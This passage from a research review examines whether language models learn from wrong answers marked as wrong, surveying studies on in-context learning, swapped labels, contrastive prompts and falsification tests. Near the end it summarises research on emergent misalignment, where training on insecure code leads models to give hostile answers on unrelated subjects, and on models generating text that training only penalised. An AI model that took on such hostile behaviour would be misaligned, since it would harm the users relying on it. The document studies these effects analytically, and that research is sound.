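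According to Zhou and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues saw these circuits form abruptly early in training, in models of various sizes, and proposed that they might be the main source of in-context learning in many language models. In a prompt of examples, an induction head could retrieve the answers that followed earlier inputs. Copying can also support fairly sophisticated inference. When Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences with fixed transition probabilities, the induction heads in effect counted how often each token had followed the current one, and their predictions approached those of an ideal Bayesian learner.

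### Where the accounts differ

More than one of these accounts can be true at once, because Bayes' rule defines the ideal prediction, while gradient descent and copying are ways of producing one. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes work in which simplified transformers carry out least squares or gradient steps and sometimes come close to the best possible Bayesian predictions. We therefore can't tell which mechanism a model uses just because its predictions closely match Bayes' rule.

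The two accounts suggest different results when a task is new. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) links recognising a skill from pretraining to Xie and colleagues' account, and learning a new skill from the prompt to research on learning functions. Which one occurs can depend on the training data. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues that the survey describes, transformers trained on a small set of linear functions behaved like a Bayesian learner choosing among those functions, while transformers trained on a larger set behaved like least squares, which works for any linear function. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models behaviour in such settings as a blend of two Bayesian predictors, one for tasks seen in training and one for tasks in general, with posterior weights that shift during training.

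The accounts also imply different effects of wrong labels. A model that only has to recognise a familiar task might do so from the inputs and the format, without correct labels. In the formula for gradient descent, each label multiplies its example's contribution, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction. An induction head would copy the labels it found, right or wrong. Whether labels matter is crucial for negative examples, since the label is what makes them negative.

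### Do models pay attention to the labels?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models prompts that normally contained 16 examples, and replaced the examples' labels with random ones. They tested six models, including GPT-3, each with two methods of prediction, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered performance by at most about 5 percentage points for nearly all the models, with average losses of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

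Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted a label directly from the input. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the prompt is laid out. This fits Xie and colleagues' theory quite well, because the inputs alone can reveal the concept.

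But random labels are a weak test of whether a model uses labels at all. Suppose a Bayesian learner is deciding whether "positive" and "negative" have their usual meanings or have been swapped, and it expects one label in ten to be a mistake. Each correctly labelled film review multiplies the odds of the usual meaning by nine, and each mislabelled review divides them by nine. With 16 random labels, about eight favour each meaning, so their effects roughly cancel and the learner falls back on its prior. With 16 wrong labels, the odds of the swapped meaning rise by a factor of $9^{16}$, or nearly two quadrillion.

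Min and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which every label was wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. The models were small, with 774 million and 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models behaved differently. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, they gave models 16 examples for each label and swapped an increasing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that fully adopted the swap would score close to 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when all were swapped. Small models' scores changed little, and the GPT-3 models' scores fell no lower than chance.

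How far examples can override a model's existing habits also depends partly on its training after pretraining. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% with swapped labels, but versions with instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) never scored below chance. The same tuning improved performance when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". It seems to have made the models better at learning labels with no prior meaning but less likely to abandon meanings they already knew. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary labels restored much of the lost ability to follow swapped labels, even though it included no swapped labels.

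Results for newer small models are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% across eight datasets when the labels were correct and 52.8% when they were swapped. On one set of film reviews, its score fell from 92.5% to 47.4%. The swapped examples clearly affected the model, but they left it close to guessing instead of teaching it the swapped meaning. The paper's main finding, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, adds no evidence because the measure only counts answers that match both the original label and the swapped one, which is impossible when the two differ.

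*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) likewise found that in-context learning alone did very poorly on a navigation puzzle when "yes" and "no" were swapped. Size is evidently not the only factor, though, because *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models of several architectures, some with little more than a billion parameters, learned swapped labels when the task was to interpret information in the prompt.

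### When the labels take over

Labels can also have too much influence. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models, which had no instruction tuning. Each model was given eight short, labelled descriptions of animals and asked to label another as "dog" or "cat". With a balanced mix of labels, the models recognised between 51% and 86% of the dogs. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", they recognised at most 12%. Qwen3-8B still recognised 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

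Liu then replaced the labels with five nonsense words. The models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that the models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of possible answers, and that this contradicts Xie and colleagues' account because varied nonsense should tell a Bayesian learner nothing. The second claim is doubtful, because eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the next label will also be nonsense, just as eight "cat" labels are, as Liu accepts, good evidence for a task in which the answer is always "cat". The results show how strongly labels can shape an answer, but don't settle which account is right.

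In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu found that the middle layers favoured the correct animal almost every time, even when all the examples were labelled "cat", but later layers overrode it. In Pythia-1B, Liu took the output of three attention layers from a run with balanced labels and inserted it into a run with only "cat" labels, which recovered about 98% of the lost probability of "dog". The information needed for the right answer was therefore still in the model, but the pattern of labels kept it from reaching the output. Liu's main tests covered models only up to 8 billion parameters, and a chat format greatly reduced the effect in one instruction-tuned Llama model.

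### Do the models update like Bayesian learners?

Experiments with labels can't measure how closely a model follows Bayes' rule, because nobody knows the model's prior over the possible tasks. Simpler problems with known correct answers make this measurement possible. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on artificial problems that the models could not have solved by memorising. One kind required eliminating hypotheses as evidence came in, much as in Mitchell's version space. The transformers matched the exact posteriors to within about a thousandth of a bit, while networks of similar capacity without attention were far less accurate. Transformers can therefore learn to do Bayesian inference almost perfectly when they are trained on problems that require it.

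General-purpose language models are less exact. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked open models to predict the flips of a biased coin. All the models initially rated heads more likely than tails. Telling models without instruction tuning how biased the coin was had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Examples worked better. Three example flips brought predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although some gap remained even after 100.

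In another test, the coin landed on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. A Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed bias would weight all flips equally. The language models adapted faster, as if they multiplied the evidence from earlier flips by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 before adding each new flip. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way, and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

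Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *BayesBench*. They showed seven open models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, 100 coin flips one at a time. The models usually adjusted their predictions in the right direction, but smaller models often adjusted too little and larger ones too much, becoming almost certain of heads or tails when the evidence justified only a moderate preference. In a second task, the models saw a person's film ratings and had to identify which of four types of viewer the person was. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but didn't reliably use that information to predict the person's rating of another film.

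Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. It applies when the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated flips of the same coin. A Bayesian learner's predictions must then have the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

After seeing the observations $Z_{1:n}$, the learner must give an outcome $z$ the same probability for the next observation as for any later one. For example, a learner with no initial preference that has seen 30 heads in 50 flips should give heads a probability of about 60% on both flip 51 and flip 100. If a language model generates flips 51 to 99 and adds them to its prompt, the probability it gives heads on flip 100 should still average about 60%, because the generated flips are not new evidence.

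Most of the models that Falck and colleagues tested passed when they generated 25 more flips after 50 real ones. GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple medical task in ordinary language. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

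This is convincing evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but small errors build up over a long run. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 22% chance of making one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this, so they mostly used short runs. The test also concerns learners that ignore order, whereas order matters in Xie and colleagues' hidden Markov models. Together, the results support a looser claim that language models shift towards hypotheses that fit their examples, but often start from odd priors, give too much weight to recent examples and misjudge the strength of the evidence.

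### Sudden changes of hypothesis

Bayesian inference could also explain abrupt changes in behaviour. For *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sequences of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, and asked whether a random process had produced them. The model was highly confident that short sequences came from a random process, but beyond a certain length it quickly became just as confident that they did not. That length varied between the nine patterns tested, but the model's confidence followed a similar curve. When asked to continue a sequence, one version of GPT-3.5 likewise switched from random-looking flips to repeating the pattern.

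The researchers take this as a sign that the model selects the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. They also argue that regression-based accounts don't predict such jumps, because in those accounts error falls steadily with more examples. Averaging results over many prompts could hide the jumps, which may be why earlier studies reported smooth improvement.

A steep curve doesn't rule out averaging, though. Suppose that a hypothesis starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 and each example multiplies its odds by ten. Its posterior is about 0.1% at first and then 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% after one to five examples. Each example provides the same amount of evidence, but most of the visible change comes from the third and fourth. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build their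 model of in-context learning on this relationship:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Here $c$ is the concept that the examples $x$ demonstrate and $c'$ is everything else. The first term on the right is the prior. The second is the evidence, which in their model grows more slowly than the number of examples. Converting the total to a probability gives an S-shaped curve, so a language model may seem unaffected by several examples and then change its answer after one or two more.

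### What a negative example requires

On any of these accounts, an example marked as wrong helps only if the mark changes how the model uses it. In the earlier list of 24-hour times, one line marks 8:45 as wrong. A Bayesian learner that uses the mark will rule out an optional leading zero, but one that overlooks it will conclude that the zero is optional, because a rule that requires the zero would never produce 8:45.

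The danger is greatest for near misses. In the gradient-descent formula, an example counts for more when it resembles the new case, so a near miss has a strong influence, and its label determines the direction of that influence. The danger would be even greater with a basic induction head, because it copies what followed a similar input even when a later word rejects it.

The experiments with swapped labels suggest that models are more likely to use such marks if they are large and the marks are consistent, and less likely if the marks conflict with what the models learned in training. But those experiments changed which answer was right and didn't include wrong answers marked as wrong.

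## Do language models learn from negative examples in a prompt?

Several groups have tested language models on prompts that contain wrong answers marked as wrong. Most of the gains are small, and some models do worse. Negative examples tend to help when the prompt puts a wrong answer and a right answer to the same question side by side, but not when the wrong answer comes from a different question. This is only a pattern across studies, since none of them varied the pairing alone.

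A negative example may also improve results only because it makes the prompt longer or because the labels around it make the request clearer. The most useful experiments therefore compare negative examples with other text of the same length, such as more right answers.

### A better answer beside a worse one

In contrastive in-context learning, the prompt includes a good and a bad reply to the same request, labeled as such. Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, tried this with GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. For questions from StackExchange's cooking forum and a general Reddit question forum, they used the highest-rated reply as the good example and the lowest-rated as the bad one. In another task, the model had to write a sentence containing five given words, and the bad example was a failed attempt.

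Gao and Das compared a prompt containing two good examples with one containing a good and a bad reply to the same request. In another version, the model also analysed the difference between the two replies before answering. The table shows how often the models included all five words.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 75.0% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| Two good examples | 77.2% | 81.0% | 90.0% |
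| One good and one bad | 80.1% | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| One good and one bad, with analysis | 83.0% | 87.2% | 94.3% |

GPT-4 scored the replies to the forum questions. ChatGPT's average score on the Reddit questions was 0.58 with two good examples, 0.65 with one good and one bad example, and 0.69 when the analysis was added. On the cooking questions, the scores were 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60. GPT-4 was also given examples of high-rated and low-rated replies, so it may have scored replies shaped by the same contrast higher. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.65 for cooking and 0.58 for Reddit).

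Gao and Das got results that were about as good, and sometimes slightly better, when they used the model's own default reply as the bad example instead of one written by a person. They suggest that people often vote a reply down because it is rude, and ChatGPT would rarely be rude anyway. A rude example may therefore teach it little, just as Winston's program learned nothing from the 60-inch lamp. ChatGPT's default replies tend to be fluent but impersonal, so they show a fault that it would otherwise repeat.

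This experiment controls for length fairly well, since Gao and Das also plotted the results against the number of tokens in the prompt. But it doesn't control for clarity, because the contrastive prompts asked for a "top-rated" answer, whereas the ordinary ones showed good replies without saying they were good. Some of the gain may therefore come from the "top-rated" label.

The bad example did not always help, either. When GPT-3 had to match a concise or detailed style, its replies had a similarity of 0.89 to the reference answers after two good examples. With one good and one bad example, this fell to 0.82 or 0.87, depending on where the bad example came from. The lower figure was worse than the 0.85 it achieved with no examples.

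### Learning from shown mistakes

Math problems allow a cleaner test because each answer is either right or wrong. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, gave seven models eight worked problems in three formats. The first contained only right answers, the second put a wrong answer before each right one, and the third also explained the mistake. In one problem, a box holds four bags of 20 cookies, and each cookie has 20 calories. The wrong answer correctly finds the calories in a bag, then divides by the number of bags instead of multiplying.

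Averaged over the models and four datasets, adding the wrong answers raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on new problems and by 4.4 points when the task was to correct somebody else's wrong answer. Adding explanations to the wrong and right answers lowered accuracy on new problems by an average of 1.9 points.

The models could evidently work out much of what explanations in the prompt would have added. Alazraki and colleagues asked them to judge answers and explain their verdicts, then had people rate 300 of these explanations from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.68 when the prompt contained only right answers, 0.98 when it also contained wrong ones, and 1.01 when it contained model explanations too.

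To control for length, the researchers added six more solved problems to the prompt that contained only right answers. This made a large difference for some models. An updated version of Cohere's Command R+ solved 75.6% of a set of school problems after eight right answers, 85.2% after fourteen right answers, and 86.3% after eight pairs of wrong and right answers. More right answers alone could therefore have produced about nine tenths of the gain seen with the pairs.

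Across all the models and tasks, adding wrong answers still worked better than adding more right answers in over 80% of comparisons, so length alone can't explain the benefit. Exceptions included the original Command R, whose accuracy on another set of problems fell from 77.6% to 70.1% when the prompt contained wrong answers.

Some of the largest gains came when the models had to label an answer as right or wrong. On competition problems, the original Command R+ had an F1 score of 16.1 after eight right answers, 17.3 after fourteen, and 59.5 after eight pairs of right and wrong answers. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The pairs may have helped mainly by giving the model examples of both labels, since the other prompts contained only right answers. Llama 3 70B's score on the same task, however, fell from 31.7 to 19.2.

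The experiment doesn't show whether close mistakes work better than distant ones, because Alazraki and colleagues used the first suitable wrong answers that weaker models produced and didn't select them for closeness. The word "Incorrect" might also make a model check its work more carefully, whatever the mistake is. A comparison with wrong answers unrelated to the question would have tested this.

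### When negative examples don't help

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, got less favourable results with GPT-3.5-Turbo. On seven reasoning datasets, they compared a prompt containing two correctly solved problems with one containing a correctly solved problem and a wrong answer. The prompt with the wrong answer tied on three datasets and did worse on the other four, by between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points. It also did worse than a prompt with no examples on six of the seven. But examples of any kind seem to have been of limited use here, because two solved problems did worse than none on four datasets.

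The wrong and right answers in these prompts were for different problems, and no correction followed the wrong one. The model had to find the mistake before it could follow the instruction to avoid it. In the cookie problem, a right answer to the same question appears directly below the wrong one, so the model can compare the two. This could explain why Liang and colleagues' results differ from Alazraki and colleagues', although the two studies also used different models and different numbers of examples.

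Liang and colleagues had more success when they used the model's mistakes only to choose correct examples and left the mistakes themselves out of the prompt. They looked for problems like the new one that the model had got wrong, then showed it similar problems that it had solved. With two examples chosen this way, the model did better on all seven datasets than with the two solved problems most similar to the new one. The gain was largest on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, where accuracy rose from 67.7% to 83.3%.

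Results from large collections of instructions are also discouraging. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) found that models performed better without the negative examples in the instructions. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) covers 1,616 tasks, each with a definition and, on average, 2.8 positive and 2.4 negative examples. The researchers trained versions of T5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on different combinations of these elements. They tested each version on unfamiliar tasks and scored it from 0 to 100 on how closely its wording matched the reference answers.

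A version trained and tested with a definition and two positive examples scored 54.3. A version that also had two negative examples scored the same, and adding explanations reduced the score to 52.6. Replacing the negative examples with two more positive ones gave 53.5. The negative examples therefore did no worse than the same number of extra positive ones, but neither improved the score.

The same study also tested versions on prompts unlike those they were trained on, and these results are more revealing. The table shows the effect of adding two negative examples to a prompt that already had a definition and two positive ones.

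| What the model trained on | Without negatives | With negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 46.4 | 44.2 |
| Two positives | 52.3 | 50.6 |
| Definition, two positives | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Definition, two positives, two negatives | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| Definition, two positives, two negatives, explanations | 51.9 | 52.5 |

All seven versions trained on definitions, positive examples or both scored 0.2 to 3.0 points lower when the prompt included negative examples. The two versions trained with negatives scored slightly higher when the prompt included them. The differences are small but consistent, and suggest that a model has to learn how to use a negative example. T5 is a small, old model, and large models follow swapped labels much better than small ones, so current models may need less of this training. Most of the other experiments on prompts with wrong answers also used models from 2024 or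 earlier.

### How many negatives, and how close?

In *C-ICL*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied the number of negative examples and how they chose them. They used three sizes of CodeLlama, a model trained on computer code, to find names in sentences and the relations between those names. One negative example used a sentence about a man called Harrington who had taught at Harvard University and the National War College. It showed a wrong answer that listed only Harvard, followed by a note marking the answer as wrong and giving the full one.

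On one set of relations, the smallest CodeLlama had an F1 score of 53.3 with C-ICL and 29.4 with CodeIE, an earlier method whose prompts contain only right answers. The whole gain can't be attributed to the negatives, because C-ICL also picks right answers from sentences similar to the one in the test. In a fairer comparison, removing only the negatives from C-ICL lowered scores for all three model sizes.

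Mo and colleagues also kept the total number of examples constant and replaced more and more of the positives with negatives. Scores rose at first, then wavered. The researchers suggest that a few negatives show the model which errors to avoid, while too many make it harder to tell right from wrong and make the prompt too long. However, every negative came with its correction, so each replacement added a wrong answer and more text without reducing the number of right answers. The experiment used just 300 test sentences, so some of the wavering may be chance.

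Mo and colleagues came closest to testing near misses in a prompt when they compared wrong answers picked at random with wrong answers that were almost right. The almost-right answers gave better and more stable results. Since both kinds had the same format, this is reasonable evidence that the choice of mistake matters. But the best method also favoured mistakes that the model made repeatedly, so it is hard to tell whether the mistakes helped because they were nearly right or because they were typical of the model. The default replies in Gao and Das's experiment were also typical of the model, and they worked well without being obviously close to the right answer.

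### Do models look for cases that would prove them wrong?

In all of these experiments, someone other than the model chose the negative examples. A rule-discovery test lets the model choose its own cases and find out whether they fit. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the original version for people in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and invited them to try other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers had to increase, but many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two.

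Someone with that guess who tries 8, 10, 12 will hear that it fits and learn nothing. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess was too narrow. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that when a guess is too broad, a case the person expects to fit can prove them wrong. If the rule is even numbers going up by two, a person who guesses "any increasing numbers" can try 1, 2, 3, expect it to fit and discover that it doesn't. Wason's test therefore makes such cases look less useful than they often are.

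In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Wason's test on eleven language models, counting the same model with and without its reasoning mode as two. Each model had up to 45 turns per game. All eleven mostly tried cases that fitted their current guess, with between 0.14 and 0.72 non-fitting cases for every fitting one. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

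The researchers then tried two techniques that had helped people. They asked the model either to construct a new case that reversed a property of its last one, or to work out two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. For the six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the opposite-case method and 57% with the two-rule method. For the other five, the opposite-case method raised it from 19% to 25%, but the two-rule method lowered it to 13%.

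The models' testing habits explain only part of their success. Turning on reasoning mode raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the model tried far fewer cases that contradicted its guess. Training did seem to change the habit. After Jhaveri and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on their own games with the opposites instruction, the models did better even without it. They also improved on a different test, in which they had to work out which objects switched on a machine.

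*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses words instead of numbers because language models have probably read about Wason's original task. A game might begin with a bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsier. These suggest "vertebrates", but the hidden category is "animals", so the model has to test something that doesn't fit its guess, such as an insect. The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games, and only 27% of its tests fit its guess. Models without extended reasoning solved at most 41%, and 66% to 82% of their tests fit their guesses.

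Across the twelve models, the correlation between the share of such tests and the success rate was −0.78. The relationship also held between individual games after the researchers allowed for differences between models. But they had designed the games so that first guesses would be too narrow, which made the most useful discovery a positive example that the guess excluded. The results show that many models are poor at asking for informative cases, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model can use a near miss that someone gives it.

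### Subtracting the influence of wrong examples

Researchers can also make use of wrong examples without relying on the model to recognise them as wrong. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, ran a model twice on each question. In one run, the prompt contained 16 correctly labelled examples. In the other, the same labels appeared beside inputs that did not match them, so that "positive" might follow a hostile film review. They then combined the two predictions:

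$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid c, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid c^-, x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer, $c$ is the set of correct examples and $c^-$ is the set of mismatched ones. The fraction is large for answers that are more probable given the correct examples than given the mismatched ones. $\alpha$ sets how much weight the fraction gets, and Peng and colleagues normally set it to 1. This method, called contrastive decoding, amounts to subtracting one set of log-probabilities from another.

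Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 60% after the correct examples and 70% after the mismatched ones. The model seems to favour "positive" whatever the examples show, but the correct examples move it towards "negative" relative to the mismatched ones. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds of "positive" become 1.5 × (1.5 / 2.33), or about 0.96. The combined probability of "positive" is then 49%, so the answer changes to "negative".

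Peng and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on seven language tasks. The method raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points over ordinary decoding. For five of the six models, at least half of the gain came from one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The method helped less when the correct examples resembled the question. For the largest Llama model, the gain was 1.8 points with random examples and 0.7 with the most similar ones.

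Whether the method worked depended on how the researchers made the wrong examples. The largest Llama model averaged 77.6% with ordinary decoding, 79.4% when the wrong examples had mismatched inputs, and 77.3% when they had the original inputs with wrong labels. Peng and colleagues had expected wrong labels to cause trouble, because changing the labels can give the model a new bias towards some of them.

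Both runs used the same format and number of examples, so a longer prompt or clearer format probably doesn't explain the gain. However, the model never saw an example marked as wrong. The formula rejected the wrong examples after the model had made its predictions. The result shows that language models respond to whether labels match their inputs, but it doesn't show that they can follow an instruction to avoid a mistake.

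Hamdan and Yuret used the same subtraction in the experiment that trained one version of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones. Accuracy jumped by nearly 15 percentage points when the number of wrong answers went from 64 to 128, whereas doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. The subtraction worked almost as well with the original model in place of the version trained on right answers. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on the science questions was 52% at first, 55% after training on right answers and 73% with the subtraction.

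The measurements also suggest why plausible wrong answers taught more than random ones. Training on right answers made those answers more probable but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training a second version on wrong answers made plausible mistakes much more probable, and right answers somewhat more probable too, although its training included no right answers. Subtracting the second version's predictions therefore removed mistakes that training on right answers had left in place.

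This is evidence about training rather than prompting. The prompt for every test question included 25 worked examples, but all of them showed correct answers.

### Learning to use a near miss

A more direct test is to prompt a model with only a teaching sequence, which is a set of examples that leaves exactly one possible rule, like the four examples that identified the interval "4 to 6". Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained small transformers from scratch on rules about strings of 0s and 1s and studied whether the models could learn from such sequences.

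One family of rules requires some positions to be 1 and others to be 0, and ignores the rest. With five positions there are 243 such rules. Suppose the first position must be 1 and the third must be 0. Four examples are enough to teach this:

| Example | Fits the rule? | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 0 | yes | 32 |
| 1 1 0 1 1 | yes | 4 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | no | 2 |
| 1 0 1 0 0 | no | 1 |

The two positive examples agree only in the positions that matter, which shows that the other positions are irrelevant. Each negative example is a near miss that differs from the top string in one position. In general, a rule with $k$ requirements needs two positive examples and $k$ near misses.

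Bhattamishra and colleagues used longer strings, of 28 positions. A transformer trained on random examples learned to infer these rules perfectly once it had seen enough examples. But when its prompt began with a teaching sequence, it couldn't use the sequence and still needed more examples. A transformer trained on prompts that began with teaching sequences reached near-perfect accuracy straight after the sequence. But it did poorly when the examples were random, much as a person who expects a helpful teacher can be misled by carelessly chosen examples. A transformer trained on both kinds of prompt did well on both.

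These results separate the quality of the examples from their number better than any of the experiments on language models. They also support the impression from T5 that models have to learn how to use negative examples. But they don't isolate the effect of near misses, because the positive examples were carefully chosen too. In another family of rules, which depend on whether an odd number of certain positions are 1, the teaching sequence contains only positive examples. Transformers performed no better than chance on these rules with random examples, but perfectly with the teaching sequence. They had learned in training to use a particular kind of teaching sequence, whether or not it contained near misses.

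Bhattamishra and colleagues also gave random examples of such rules to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2. With strings of up to seven positions, the models did at least as well as a method that copies the label of the most similar earlier string. In GPT-2, the researchers found attention heads that came close to implementing this method. Copying the nearest label is a poor way to use near misses. In the five-position example, the string 0 1 0 1 1 breaks the rule, but the most similar earlier string, 1 1 0 1 1, fits it, so the method would give the wrong answer even though the earlier examples contain enough information to find the right one. To get it right, a learner has to identify which position separated a near miss from a positive example and apply that difference to the new string.

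The study left open whether pretrained language models can do this. One test, which none of these studies ran, would be to give a model the same two positive examples followed by either the two near misses or two strings that break both requirements, such as 0 1 1 1 1 and 0 0 1 0 1. The prompts would have the same length, format and number of negative examples, but the near misses would leave one possible rule and the more distant strings would leave three.

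## Can an example marked as wrong teach the wrong thing?

If a model takes in a negative example but ignores the label marking it as wrong, the example can teach the opposite of what its writer intended. Two processes affect whether this happens, and they may have opposite effects. Priming makes content more likely because it has appeared in the context, however it is labelled. In inference from the label, the model uses the label to work out whether the content is wanted. Researchers can separate the two by giving a model the same content labelled as right and as wrong, and comparing both results with a version that leaves the content out. Priming alone would increase the behaviour by the same amount under either label. If the model relies on the label, it should show the behaviour more often than in the version without the content when the content is labelled as right, and less often when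 it is labelled as wrong.

### Insecure code with warnings

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for this failure in training. Enkhbayar fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on ordinary code mixed with a little other material. For one version, that material was insecure code presented as correct, and for another it was insecure code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar then asked each version for code that handled databases, files or logins, and counted how often the output was insecure.

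| Material added in training | Insecure outputs |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of security flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in fiction and news | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

The warnings made no statistically significant difference. Enkhbayar concludes that the model learned which text tends to follow a warning rather than what the warning means.

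The experiment was probably small. The paper doesn't give the number of outputs per version, but every rate is a multiple of 1/30. If each version produced 30 outputs, the model trained with warnings wrote insecure code 23 times, the one trained without them 25 times, and the original model 5 times. With so few outputs, the warnings could have reduced insecure code by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. The rise from the original model to the trained ones is much too large to be chance.

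The version trained on extra secure code shows that fine-tuning on code does not by itself make a model less secure. A more serious problem is that the warned code was part of the text the model learned to predict, so training directly rewarded it for writing a warning followed by insecure code. Every output from the version trained on warned code contained the warning text, including the roughly one quarter that had no insecure code. The count also does not distinguish outputs that label their code unsafe from those that present unsafe code as sound. A version with the same warnings around secure code would have helped to show whether the model connected the warnings with the flaws.

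Enkhbayar also examined the internal activity of a second model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature associated with running code was strongly active when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and weakly active when it wrote secure code. This is poor evidence that the model couldn't represent the warning, because the insecure code was similar in both cases. The trained model could still avoid the flaws. Telling it to write secure code had no effect, but telling it that its training might have been compromised reduced the rate of flawed code to zero.

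A label can have a much larger effect when it is an instruction at the start of each training example. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. They then trained it on the same answers, each preceded by the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without the instruction, this version almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that because the instruction already makes the model answer in Spanish, training changes the model's general habits less.

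They found something similar with insecure code. Models trained on it can also start giving hostile answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. A system prompt that accounted for the bad code, for example by saying that the model's code often had subtle errors, greatly reduced this side effect. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors did not. But when the prompt described the assistant as malicious in general, the model still wrote insecure code after the researchers removed the prompt. The label mainly affected how far the behaviour spread. The model learned the narrow behaviour either way, which fits Enkhbayar's result.

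### Text that training only penalised

Enkhbayar's training never penalised the insecure code. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, had already asked whether a model could learn to produce text that its training only ever penalised. The model was Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards, and the text was 2,560 invented passwords, each 16 tokens long with 26 possible tokens at each position.

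The model first learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then used DPO to make the 2,560 chosen passwords very unlikely after that word, which required the model to memorise them. In the last stage, the model learned to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse", while the penalties after "regular" continued. Training never rewarded the remaining 5% in any context.

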